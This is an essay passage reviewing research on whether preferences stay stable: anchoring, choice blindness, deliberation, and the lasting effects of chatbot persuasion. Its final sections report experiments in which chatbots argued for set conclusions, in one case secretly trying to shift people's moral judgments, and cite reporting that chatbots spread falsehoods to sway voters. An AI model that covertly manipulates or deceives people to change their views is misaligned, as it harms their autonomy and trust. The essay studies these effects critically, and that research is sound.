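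The third study comes closest to an ordinary retest, because it included people who never saw a random price. Compared with them, people who had seen a low random price changed their offers less over a week, by about $4 per product. They had initially offered about $18 less than the others, and a week later they still offered about $13 less. High random prices raised offers by about $5 at first, but the difference had disappeared a week later.

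The people with the most arbitrary prices sometimes had the most stable ones. Yoon and Fong suggest that considering a low price made people think harder about what they would pay. Part of the difference may arise simply because people who offer less money have less room to change their offers. Raising an offer from $20 to $22 and raising one from $40 to $44 are both 10% increases, but the second is twice as many dollars. Either way, a researcher who trusted the people whose offers changed least would have trusted those with the more arbitrary prices.

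Chapman and Johnson's explanation of anchoring could also explain why it persists. They propose that a number brings to mind the features of a thing that fit that number, and makes other features harder to think of. A price of $80 for a keyboard might make a buyer think of how solid it feels, while a price of $10 might make her think of how rarely she would use it. If she remembers those features, they could go on affecting her judgment after she has forgotten the number. They would also be good reasons for her judgment, though it would be arbitrary that she thought of them and not others.

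### Practice with one set of options

Experience can stabilise preferences for better reasons, and Hoeffler and Ariely studied which kinds of experience do so. They had 84 students learn about unpleasant sounds that differed in loudness, duration and the number of points they earned. Some students made 20 hard choices, in which each sound was better in some way. Others made 20 easy choices, in which the two sounds were identical except that one earned fewer points. The rest read descriptions of the sounds or listened to them without choosing. Everyone then made 45 hard choices between new sounds and rated those sounds afterwards.

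The students who had started with easy choices were more confident in their later choices than those who had started with hard ones. Hoeffler and Ariely concluded that the students who started with easy choices were also less consistent, meaning that their choices contradicted their final ratings more often. The evidence for this is weaker, because the total number of contradictions did not differ significantly between the groups. However, contradictions became less common over the 45 choices in every group except the one that had started with hard choices. The students in that group may already have learned what they preferred, while the others were still working it out.

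In a later experiment, 39 students made 12 choices among microwave ovens, picking one of three each time, then rated all the ovens. About 60% of their first six choices contradicted their ratings, compared with 49% of the last six. Random picks would have contradicted them about two-thirds of the time. The later choices were also closer in time to the ratings, which could have improved the match even if the students' preferences had not become more settled. The researchers did not ask people again after a delay in any of these experiments.

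People can also become consistent by learning something other than what they want. Suppose a shop sells a light stroller for £300 and a heavy one for £200, and a father can't decide between them. The shop then adds a second light stroller for £340 that is no better than the first. Many buyers will now choose the £300 model because it is clearly better value than the £340 one. If the father sees displays like this every week, he may learn to look for the model that obviously beats another, and choose a light stroller each time. But if the shop replaces the £340 stroller with a second heavy one at £240, the original heavy one becomes the obvious bargain, and he may switch because he never worked out how much a light stroller was worth to him.

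Amir and Levav (2008) studied this problem in *Choice Construction Versus Preference Construction*. People who chose repeatedly from sets with such a shortcut became consistent as long as the kind of set stayed the same, but were less consistent when it changed. People whose practice forced them to weigh one advantage against another were more consistent after the change. Amir and Levav concluded that the first group had learned how to choose from a particular kind of set, not what they preferred. A retest that always uses the same set can't show which of the two someone has learned.

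### Liking something because you chose it

A choice can also become more stable if people like an option more after choosing it. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate some household appliances, let them choose one of two to keep, and asked them to rate the appliances again. They tended to rate the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. For decades, psychologists took results like this to mean that people justify their choices to themselves.

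Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that the same pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman rates two toasters 6 out of 10, but her ratings are imprecise and she really likes one of them a point more than the other. She chooses the one she likes more 80% of the time, so on average she likes the toaster she chooses 0.6 points more than the other (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1). If she rates them again, with errors unrelated to the first ones, she will rate the chosen toaster 0.6 points higher on average. The gap comes from a preference she already had, which her first ratings didn't show.

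Researchers can measure the size of this false effect by having some people rate the options twice before choosing. If the gap between the options they later choose and reject widens from the first rating to the second, the choice can't be the cause. Chen and Risen found that the gap did widen, so at least some of the effect in earlier studies was not caused by choosing. But later experiments that corrected for this have generally found that choosing also changes preferences.

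Another solution is to use choices that can't reveal any preference. In a 2010 experiment, Tali Sharot and colleagues flashed meaningless symbols on a screen and led people to believe they were choosing between holiday destinations shown too briefly to see. The researchers picked the "chosen" destination at random. People still rated it more highly afterwards, but not when they thought a computer had made the choice. In a later study of ordinary choices between destinations, Sharot and colleagues found that the change in ratings was still there two and a half to three years later. But Yoon and Fong also cite studies in which changes in preference disappeared within days.

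### Defending a choice you didn't make

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that an outcome differs from what one chose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2014) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed no more than a third of the switches. When they saw the same pairs again, they were more likely to choose the face they had first rejected, and they rated it as more attractive when they saw it on its own. Chen and Risen's objection has less force here, because any preference revealed by the first choice was for the other face.

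Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) did something similar with political opinions. They secretly switched some of people's questionnaire answers to the opposite side, then showed them the altered answers. People corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, their opinions on the same issues had moved towards the altered answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments for the altered answers than among those who had only confirmed them.

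People who accept an altered answer may not have felt strongly about the issue, or may have misreported their opinion, so some of them might have changed their views anyway. This can't easily explain why giving arguments made the shift larger. The experiment therefore complicates the idea that people who can give reasons have considered preferences. These people had stated reasons in their own words, but had looked for them only because they were tricked. Many could presumably have argued just as well for their original answer.

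### Reasons that shift with the decision

People may also adjust their reasons to suit a choice while they are still making it. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students to rate features of jobs, such as working in a cubicle or having a short commute. The students then chose between two imaginary job offers, one with better pay and more holiday and the other with a private office and a shorter commute. They rated the same features again immediately after choosing and a week later.

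Immediately after choosing a job, the students rated its good features more favourably and its bad features less unfavourably than before. On a scale from −5 to 5, their ratings favoured the chosen job by an average of 0.41 points before the choice, 0.95 points just after it and 0.10 points a week later. In a second experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, ratings returned to near their starting levels within 15 minutes in three of the four groups of choosers. The exception was the group that had chosen the better-paid job in the original pair.

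A week may not have been enough to undo every effect. The students had also rated how important different aspects of a job were. Before choosing, they rated the aspects on which their eventual choice was better and those on which it was worse as equally important. After choosing, they rated the first group about 1.3 points higher on a nine-point scale, and a week later they still rated it 0.4 points higher. With only 28 students, the remaining difference could easily be chance.

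Simon and colleagues think these shifts help people make a difficult decision, and that it is useful for them to fade so that people aren't tied to the same priorities next time. But the jobs were imaginary, and the researchers told the students before the final ratings that neither was still available, so the students had no reason to keep justifying their choice. Simon and colleagues suggest that the shifts might last longer when people keep returning to a decision, for example when someone regrets buying a car every time she fills the tank.

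This partly explains why a choice can outlast the reasons for it. Someone who takes a job because she has talked herself into liking cubicles may soon dislike them as much as before. A month later, she may still say she made the right choice, because she remembers making it or has come to like the job for other reasons. A researcher who asked only about the job would miss the change, which would show up if she rated cubicles again.

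### Inherent preferences and constructed ones

In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), Itamar Simonson argued that researchers had overemphasized how context shapes preferences. He proposed that people also have inherent preferences, which exist before they encounter a product and may become apparent only when they try it. Someone who has never thought about pillows might be disposed to sleep well on a soft one, whatever a shop display leads her to buy. On this view, a random number may briefly distort a person's answer without changing the underlying preference.

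Yoon and Fong's results count against this as a general account, since some distortions lasted for weeks. In *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), Bettman, Luce and Payne objected that construction and stability are compatible. They also found the idea of an inherent preference unclear, because context can affect how much people enjoy something as well as how much they expect to enjoy it. If the shop's description of a pillow changes how well the woman sleeps, her night's sleep doesn't reveal a context-free preference either. They thought it more useful to study the conditions under which preferences become stable.

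A constructed preference can therefore be both stable and good, provided that it rests on reasons. Moving the shop display can help show whether the father's preference does. This works best before he has formed a preference, because once an arbitrary influence has shaped it, removing the influence may change nothing. The random price still affected the later prices that Yoon and Fong's participants named, even though they could no longer see it. Yoon and Fong could detect this effect only because they had given different people different numbers, which is impossible with one father choosing one stroller.

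It helps to check whether a person's preference fits with her other preferences that the same influence is unlikely to have reached. When Ariely and colleagues asked people to rank the scream among other annoyances, such as missing a bus, the random number had no detectable effect on the ranking. It also didn't clearly affect whether people would rather hear the scream or have a vice squeeze their finger. The prices were consistent with each other but only loosely connected to people's other preferences. Someone who demands $7 to hear the scream but would happily sit through it to avoid a $2 fine probably hasn't worked out how much she minds the noise.

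Some arbitrary preferences are harmless. If two strollers are equally good for the father, he can pick one because he likes the box, stick with it and save himself an afternoon. An arbitrary preference does more harm when the options differ in ways that matter to him, or when someone else can gain by setting his starting point. The students in the noise auctions, for example, accepted 8 cents or 59 cents for much the same work, depending on which number the experimenter had mentioned first.

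A preference can also stop being arbitrary. Suppose the father buys the light stroller because it is by the door, then carries it up four flights of stairs every day for a year. If he now says he prefers light strollers because of the stairs, he has a good reason, and it doesn't matter that he chose his first one arbitrarily. He would have said "light" both before and after he had that reason, so the answer alone wouldn't show when his preference became considered.

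## Does thinking a choice over make the preference more stable?

The father who carried a stroller upstairs for a year found a reason for his preference by living with it. He could have looked for one sooner by thinking the choice over, and it seems natural to expect that his preference would then have lasted longer. Designers of reflection aids rely on this expectation. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) describe an AI system that questions people about their values, and justify it partly by citing consumer research in which people who reflected gave more stable answers.

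Thinking could make a preference stable in two senses. Suppose 100 parents choose between two strollers in March, half of them then think the choice over, and a researcher asks everyone again in April and May. The parents who thought it over may change their answers more than the others between March and April, because thinking sometimes changes people's minds. If thinking produces a settled preference, they should change their answers less than the others between April and May. Studies of reflection often cover only one of these intervals, which explains some of their apparent disagreement.

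### Attitudes formed with effort

The best-known argument that thinking makes attitudes last comes from research on persuasion. In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that people can form an attitude by working through the arguments or by relying on a cue, such as how much they like the speaker. Someone who works through the arguments connects the attitude to other things she knows, so she should keep it longer. In 1992, Curtis Haugtvedt and Petty compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who don't. A persuasive message changed both groups' attitudes about equally, but the change lasted longer among those who enjoy thinking and held up better against an opposing message.

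This is only indirect evidence about the father. People who enjoy thinking differ from others in many ways, and the researchers could not assign that trait at random. The message also argued for one side, so the experiments show that effort helps people keep a conclusion someone else supplied, but not what happens when people think without anyone steering them.

Repeated choosing may also make preferences for unfamiliar goods more stable. Researchers in the Netherlands asked people what they would pay to protect parts of the North Sea, and later asked them again. Valuations based on repeated choices were more stable than valuations based on a single yes-or-no question about one price. The people who chose repeatedly may have worked out what protecting the sea was worth to them. But several answers also give a more precise estimate of a person's valuation than one answer does, and the prices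 in the earlier questions may have acted as anchors, as the random prices did in the keyboard experiments.

### A weekend of discussion

A deliberative poll comes closer to letting people reflect without pushing them toward an answer. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, then bring the participants together to discuss the issues, with balanced briefing materials to read and experts who disagree to question. Then they repeat the survey. Participants may argue with each other, but the organisers don't favour an answer.

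In September 2019, 523 American registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined the voters' answers on the 26 most polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). They measured this score before the weekend, at the end of the weekend and ten months later. The last column of the table gives the retained share, which is the effect at follow-up divided by the effect straight after the discussion.

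| Issue | Before | Straight after | Ten months later | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 28% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 15% |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 92% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | none |
| All five | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

By the following summer, only a third of the change remained overall, and even that seemed to disappear when Fishkin and colleagues compared the participants with a control group who had only filled in the questionnaires. The control group's average had hardly changed over the weekend, so the people who hadn't deliberated had the steadier averages.

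Fishkin and colleagues don't think this undermines the exercise. Its purpose is to find out what the public would think when the arguments are fresh, and they expect participants to drift back as memories fade and they return to their usual friends and news. On this view, a considered judgment doesn't have to last. That is reasonable, but it makes a later retest a poor way to check whether the weekend worked, because a participant who has forgotten the arguments and one who has since heard better ones would both return to their old answers.

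Voting intentions, however, still differed a year after the weekend. Among participants, 59.5% intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement, and they found no sign that different kinds of people had dropped out of the two groups. It is still odd that a weekend had such a large effect on voting a year later when its effect on policy views had mostly vanished.

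Other deliberative events have had more lasting effects on opinion. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* project on democratic reform, more than 500 people discussed how the United States runs its elections. Support for letting people with felony convictions vote after leaving prison rose from 50% to 65% and had fallen to 58% three months later, a retained share of 53%. Opposition to letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility rose from 49% to 72% and then fell to 59%, a retained share of 43%. Support for auditing a random sample of ballots rose from 57% to 64% and stayed there. But the organisers reported only the policy changes that were still significant after three months, so these figures overstate how well a typical change lasted.

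*Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls* describes a six-day panel on energy and climate whose members changed their opinions in two of five policy areas. Both changes lasted at least six months. A narrower subject or a shorter follow-up may explain why opinion changes were more stable after these events than after the one in Dallas, where participants covered five subjects in a weekend and then went home during a presidential campaign.

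Averages before and after a discussion can also hide many changes of opinion. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* describes a Danish poll held in 2000 on joining the euro. Support rose from 45% to 56% and opposition from 37% to 43%, which implies that the share on neither side fell from 18% to about 1%. At least a fifth of the participants changed their minds more than once. Many people seem to have arrived without a settled preference and left with one, some after favoring each side at some point.

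Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, examined whether people who deliberate keep their positions relative to each other. They analysed two online deliberative polls covering 32 countries, the first with 6,342 people and the second with 1,529. When people were ranked by their answers before and after the discussion, the ranking changed more among those who deliberated than among those who only took the surveys, on 97% of questions in the first poll and 93% in the second. Deliberation therefore seems to reshuffle opinions as well as shifting them all in one direction.

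If people are really thinking, the March-to-April comparison should show changes in their answers. The April-to-May comparison is harder to find. Follow-up averages show whether a group kept its new position, but not whether people who deliberated now change their answers less often than those who didn't.

### Giving reasons for a poster

Thinking can also lead people to choices they like less later. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed 43 female students five posters. Two were of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The others wrote about their choice of university and subject. Each student then rated the posters and, as a surprise, got to choose one to take home.

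All but one of the 21 students in the control group took a painting. Of the 22 who had given reasons, 14 took a painting and 8 took a humorous poster. About 25 days later, the researchers telephoned the students to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and meant to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. The students who had given reasons were less satisfied than the control group. The difference was roughly 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large, but with only 40 students interviewed, it could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.1 to 1.4.

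Wilson and colleagues think that people can't always say what makes them like something, so they list whatever is easy to put into words. People can easily explain why a cat on a rope is funny but find it hard to explain what is good about a Monet. The students gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, and their ratings closely followed their reasons (a correlation of 0.93). At home, they presumably stopped analysing the poster, and their usual taste returned.

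The students who gave reasons and still took a painting were also less satisfied than the control group. This doesn't fit the explanation well, since they had ended up with what students like them usually choose. But the groups were too small to support a firm conclusion, and students had sorted themselves into them by choosing. The researchers also didn't ask the students to choose again. They measured regret, and someone can regret a choice without changing her preference, for example because the poster looks wrong in her room.

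In the same line of research, *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) describes a study in which 49 students compared strawberry jams. Those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert tasters than those who didn't. Wilson and colleagues later conceded that agreement with experts is a doubtful standard, because there is nothing wrong with preferring a jam that experts dislike. They meant satisfaction weeks later to be a better standard.

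### Thinking harder for two seconds

*The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009) provides the most direct evidence that deliberation makes preferences less stable. In its first experiment, 32 students rated how attractive they found some Chinese characters, then rated eight of them again about 50 minutes later. The researchers told half of the students to think hard and look for clear reasons, and the other half to go with their first impression. The students used a 50-point scale with no visible numbers, so they could hardly have repeated their answers from memory. Ratings moved by an average of 7.9 points among the students who deliberated and 5.8 among those who didn't.

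Three more experiments compared deliberation with quick judgment:

- When 73 students rated paintings, half of them from the Museum of Modern Art and half from the Museum of Bad Art, ratings moved by 3.8 points with deliberation and 3.1 without. Deliberation didn't help students tell the two kinds apart.
- When 60 students tasted jellybeans, ratings moved by 4.7 points with deliberation, 3.2 with first impressions and 3.4 with no instructions. Deliberation therefore seems to have made people less consistent than they ordinarily are.
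- When 90 students rated imaginary flats, deliberation made ratings of flats with nine features less consistent (6.6 points compared with 5.2). It made no clear difference for flats with three.

These effects are moderate to large, between about 0.4 and 0.9 standard deviations. But "thinking a choice over" is too strong a description of what the students did. In the first experiment, those who deliberated took 4.6 seconds over each character, and those who went with their first impression took 2.4. The ratings were less than an hour apart, and an extra shift of two points out of 50 would change a person's choice only between options she already rated about equally.

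The statistical evidence is also weaker than five experiments would suggest, because the main results all fell close to the usual threshold for significance, with *p*-values between about 0.03 and 0.06. A real effect would normally produce some clearer results across that many experiments, so a larger replication would be valuable. Several teams, including Calvillo and Penaloza (2009) in *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?*, failed to reproduce a related claim by Dijksterhuis, that people make better complex decisions after a period of distraction than after conscious thought. Their experiments tested the quality of decisions, so they weaken the theory behind the finding about consistency but don't refute the finding.

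Other researchers have found similar patterns by different methods. In *Reasoning and the weighting of attributes in attitude judgments*, Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone (1996) had people judge 64 cartoon faces that differed in six features, such as a straight or crooked nose, and had others judge 60 yearbook photographs. People who analysed their reasons weighed the features less consistently from one face to the next. For example, they might count a crooked nose against one face and overlook it in another. That could make repeated ratings unstable, but the study didn't test whether people's opinions of the same face changed. Lee, Amir and Ariely (2009) found in five experiments that people chose between products more consistently when they relied more on their emotional reactions (*In Search of Homo Economicus*).

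### When thinking steadies an answer

Whether thinking helps probably depends on how a person would have answered without it. The woman who based her answer to the hospital-tax question on a single passing thought would give steadier answers if she considered more of her thoughts first.

Suppose another woman has ten thoughts about the tax, seven of them in favour, but normally answers on gut feeling and says "yes" 95% of the time. Two of her answers will differ only 9.5% of the time. If somebody asks for her reasons, and she goes with the majority of the first three thoughts that come to mind, her answers will differ 30% of the time. A little thinking makes her answers *less* stable because it replaces a steady reaction with whichever three thoughts come up first. Her answers would become steady again only if she kept thinking until she had considered everything that mattered to her.

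The students rating Chinese characters were probably more like the second woman. They had a first impression to go on, and a few extra seconds gave them time to think of one or two reasons but not to weigh them. Deliberative polls suit people like the first woman, who often have no settled reaction to a proposal. Participants get two or three days, new facts and the arguments on both sides.

More time may not be enough without new information. Wilson and colleagues mention an experiment in which people who analysed their reasons on four separate occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once. Knowledge seems to matter more. In the poster experiment, giving reasons reduced later satisfaction mainly among students who had taken few art courses, although the difference between them and the other students was not statistically significant on the usual test. Wilson and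 colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people's beliefs about a subject are mostly consistent with one another, so it matters less which of them come to mind. Hoeffler and Ariely's work on experience with hard choices suggests something similar.

The effect of analysing reasons also depends on the kind of choice. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener. People can easily say why they like one, and the reasons they give are probably the real ones, so analysing them should do little harm. The father's stroller is more like a can opener than a Monet, because its weight, price and width are easy to describe and are most of what he will care about. A choice of partner or of somewhere to live may depend much more on things that people find hard to put into words. In such cases, focusing on a feeling without trying to explain it seems to disturb people's attitudes less than listing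 reasons does.

A drop in consistency also doesn't necessarily mean that people have thought badly. In the last of Nordgren and Dijksterhuis's experiments, 93 students rated Chinese characters by different methods. Ratings moved by 5.6 points among those who considered only symmetry, 6.8 among those who looked for their own reasons, and 7.3 among those who considered five features. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis treat the extra movement as a cost of complex deliberation. But like some of the steadiest people in the kidney experiments, the students who considered only symmetry were consistent because they left things out.

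### Reflection with an AI system

AI systems already help run some deliberation of this kind. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, by the team behind the Dallas weekend, describes climate discussions in which an automated moderator managed 104 small groups on video. It gave each speaker 45 seconds at a time, prompted quiet participants, stepped in when someone was rude, and asked the group whether it had covered the arguments on each proposal. The 962 participants changed their views significantly on 66 of 72 questions. A year later, those who considered climate change important to their vote were more likely than other participants to want a Democratic Congress, a link that hardly existed in the control group. This suggests that participants had formed a lasting connection between the issue and their vote, but it is little evidence of whether their new policy preferences lasted. The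 moderator also only kept the discussion going, while the reasons came from the briefing materials, the experts and the other participants.

A chatbot that talks to one person at a time can have more influence on what she thinks about. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, randomly assigned 400 people to talk to a language model about either intellectual humility (recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong) or an unrelated topic for the same length of time. In the humility conversations, the model explained the idea, helped people apply it to examples, and then asked them to come up with their own, questioning their assumptions throughout. Participants answered six questions about their intellectual humility before and after the conversation, and again 14 days later.

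On a seven-point scale, scores rose by 0.26 points after the conversation about humility and by 0.07 points after the other one. The 0.19-point difference was the same two weeks later, although the data are compatible with a loss of up to about half of it. Individual scores also changed by different amounts. The correlation between scores before and after the conversation was 0.80 for people who discussed humility and 0.90 for the rest. Reflection therefore made scores less stable from before to after the conversation, even though its average effect lasted over the next two weeks.

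Intellectual humility is a disposition, not a preference between options, and people may keep a new view of themselves more easily than a choice between two treatments or two jobs. The conversation also taught people that humility is valuable, so they could have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for, both straight away and two weeks later. If people did become humbler, they might even change their preferences more readily when they heard a good argument.

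Blair and colleagues' system deals with something closer to preferences. In one study, 21 people described what they meant by "respectful" behaviour while watching simulated agents pick apples in a shared orchard. In another, nine people decided what a driverless car should do when it couldn't avoid harming someone. Participants first commented on a few examples. The system, which ran on the now outdated GPT-3.5, then guessed which features they were relying on and suggested others to consider. Participants could revise their view, and in the first study a third of them returned to the examples to do so. They then answered questions about the cases that were hardest for the system to predict.

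After about 15 minutes of this, each person judged 50 new cases. The system predicted their judgments with 68% accuracy in the orchard study and 65% in the driving study, compared with 59% and 53% for a version without the reflective dialogue. Blair and colleagues take this as evidence that reflection helps. It probably helped people explain themselves, but part of the advantage may simply be that the conversation changed some people's definitions of respect, and the version without the dialogue predicted their judgments without information from it.

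Blair and colleagues collected the judgments right after the conversation and did not ask again later. Their method moves on once the user confirms that her view is stable, but her confirmation reflects how settled she feels at that moment. In interviews, several participants said the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect meant. A person who adopted a suggested feature might still endorse it a month later, or might return to her old definition, as the students seem to have returned to their old taste in posters.

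## How long do changes last when an AI sets out to persuade?

Blair and colleagues wanted their system to help people find their own definition of respect. In research on AI persuasion, by contrast, experimenters choose a conclusion and tell a chatbot to argue for it. This lets them measure how far people's views move toward that conclusion and how much of the change remains weeks or months later.

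The usual measure is the retained share, as in the deliberative polls. It describes the group as a whole, so a retained share of 40% could mean that everyone kept 40% of their change, or that 40% of people kept all of it and the rest went back to their old view.

### Political opinions after a month and after ten

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults discuss political issues with chatbots for about nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o shifted opinions by 2.9 points out of 100 more than reading a message it had written. That was 41% more, so the conversation must have shifted opinions by about 10 points in total. A month later, 36% of the effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another.

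Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, waited longer. They compared newer AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers, on ten British policy questions. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of roughly 4,000 people rated their agreement again. Among these people, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so 14% of it remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, so 5% remained. These two percentages may not differ, because the human persuaders' later effect could plausibly have been as high as 1.9 points, about a quarter of the original.

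Most of the effect seems to fade early. If three-fifths of it faded every month, only about one ten-thousandth would remain after ten months, far less than 14%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and issues, but Yoon and Fong's random prices also lost most of their influence in the first week.

The small effect that remains suggests that people weren't only humouring the researchers, since they would have had little reason to keep that up for months. The AI models' effect also faded no faster than the human persuaders', which is some evidence against the theory that attitudes last when people have worked through the arguments. The AI models sent nearly 300 words at a time, almost instantly, which may have left people little chance to think of objections.

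A persuader can also change how sure people are. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,968 people talked to GPT-4, which tried to strengthen their stated political views, tried to weaken them, or talked about something else. Attempts to weaken people's views lowered their confidence for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen them had no detectable effect. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that an agreeable assistant will entrench its user's opinions. However, people who are already confident have little room to become more so, and a single conversation is weak evidence about the effects of months of agreement.

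### Voters and opposing chatbots

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned American voters to talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 people took part. Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points towards him on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards her. Voters whose chatbot agreed with them hardly moved.

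Lin and colleagues contacted people again more than a month later. They checked how much of each person's immediate change remained and got a figure of 34%. When they compared the two groups of voters directly, the figure was 26%, and the remaining difference was not distinguishable from zero. The evidence for lasting change is therefore weaker than *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, suggests. The commentary puts the retained share at about a third and treats this as an answer to critics who thought the first shifts were volatile.

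Random error can make the first method show a lasting change when there was none. Suppose a woman's usual rating is 60, but she says 50 before the conversation because she misjudges the scale. She says 60 afterwards and 60 again a month later. The chatbot appears to have moved her by 10 points for good, though she never changed her mind. Lin and colleagues adjusted for the first rating, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If nobody changed their mind, and random error lowered the correlation between any two of their ratings to *r*, the adjusted method would still produce a retained share of *r* ÷ (1 + *r*). With a correlation of 0.9, that is 47%. Lin and colleagues tested their method with simulations, but these assumed that the first two ratings contained no random error.

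The direct comparison doesn't have this flaw, but it is imprecise. Right after the conversations, the pro-Harris chatbot made people 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her, relative to the other chatbot, and the pro-Trump chatbot made them 2.2 points more likely to say they would vote for him. At follow-up, the differences were 3.0 points and almost zero, so the same experiment gives retained shares of 97% and 2%.

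### What a control group changes

In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) studied factual beliefs, where it is easier to tell whether a change is an improvement. They asked 375 people to rate 16 myths about psychology, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. Some then talked to an AI model that tried to correct the myth they believed most strongly. Others read a textbook-style passage about theirs, or chatted with the model about a neutral topic such as pets.

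Among people who stayed to the end, the corrective conversation lowered average belief in the myth from 91 points out of 100 to 52. Two months later it was 57. Before adjusting for the control group, that means 88% of the change remained. But belief also fell from 89 to 75 in the control group, who had chatted about neutral topics. Regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a less extreme one, probably explains part of that fall. Corbett and Tangen had picked each person's highest rating, which was likely to contain some upward error. Measured against the control group, the conversation's effect was 37 points at first and 20 after two months, so 55% of it remained. The textbook passage had a smaller initial effect, of which 44% remained.

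The table lists the studies by length of follow-up. One of them, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reports an experiment on moral judgment in which regression to the mean is a more serious problem.

| Follow-up | Study and design | Effect straight after | Effect at follow-up | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Teng and colleagues: 47 people; first rating set the chatbot's direction | 0.5 points more lenient, 1.3 points stricter (nine-point scale) | 0.7 points more lenient, 1.5 points stricter | 134% and 118%, before allowing for regression to the mean |
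| Up to three weeks | *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*: strengthening, weakening or neutral chat, at random | Lower confidence after weakening | Still lower | – |
| One month | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: persuasion or none, at random | About 10 points | About 4 points | 36–42% |
| Over a month | Lin and colleagues: chatbots for opposing candidates, at random | 2.3 to almost 4 points among opponents | No clear difference between groups | 26% or 34%, depending on method |
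| Two months | Corbett and Tangen: AI correction or neutral chat, at random | 37 points | 20 points | 55% |
| Five to ten months | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: AI persuasion or neutral chat, at random | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Five to ten months | The same experiment, human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

### Did the moral judgments really stay moved?

Teng and colleagues asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does poor work and a player passing the ball only to his close friends. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and secretly tried to change the rating. For the other four, it talked about something neutral, such as cats and dogs. About two weeks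 later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, and if it was below 5, the chatbot argued for strictness. The chatbot argued in a random direction only when the rating was exactly 5. The high ratings fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and 6.81 two weeks later. The low ratings, which came from only 26 people, rose from an average of 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Average ratings of the acts the chatbot hadn't discussed stayed between 5.4 and 5.6.

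Teng and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had changed people's moral values, and that the effect had, if anything, grown. They considered it important that the same people had become stricter about some acts and more lenient about others. Regression to the mean would also produce this pattern. Someone who rates an act 8 is more likely to have been in an unusually harsh mood than an unusually mild one, so her next rating will tend to be lower. Likewise, a rating of 2 will tend to rise. The average for the undiscussed acts can't show this, because it combines high ratings that fall with low ratings that rise.

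The researchers recognised the problem and split the undiscussed acts in the same way, into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below it. These ratings didn't change significantly within the first few minutes, whereas ratings of the discussed acts moved towards the chatbot's position, which is fair evidence of an immediate effect. But someone who has talked about cats for five minutes can easily remember her rating and repeat it, while someone who has discussed the act has reason to judge it afresh. Some of the movement might therefore have happened even if the chatbot had discussed the act without taking a side.

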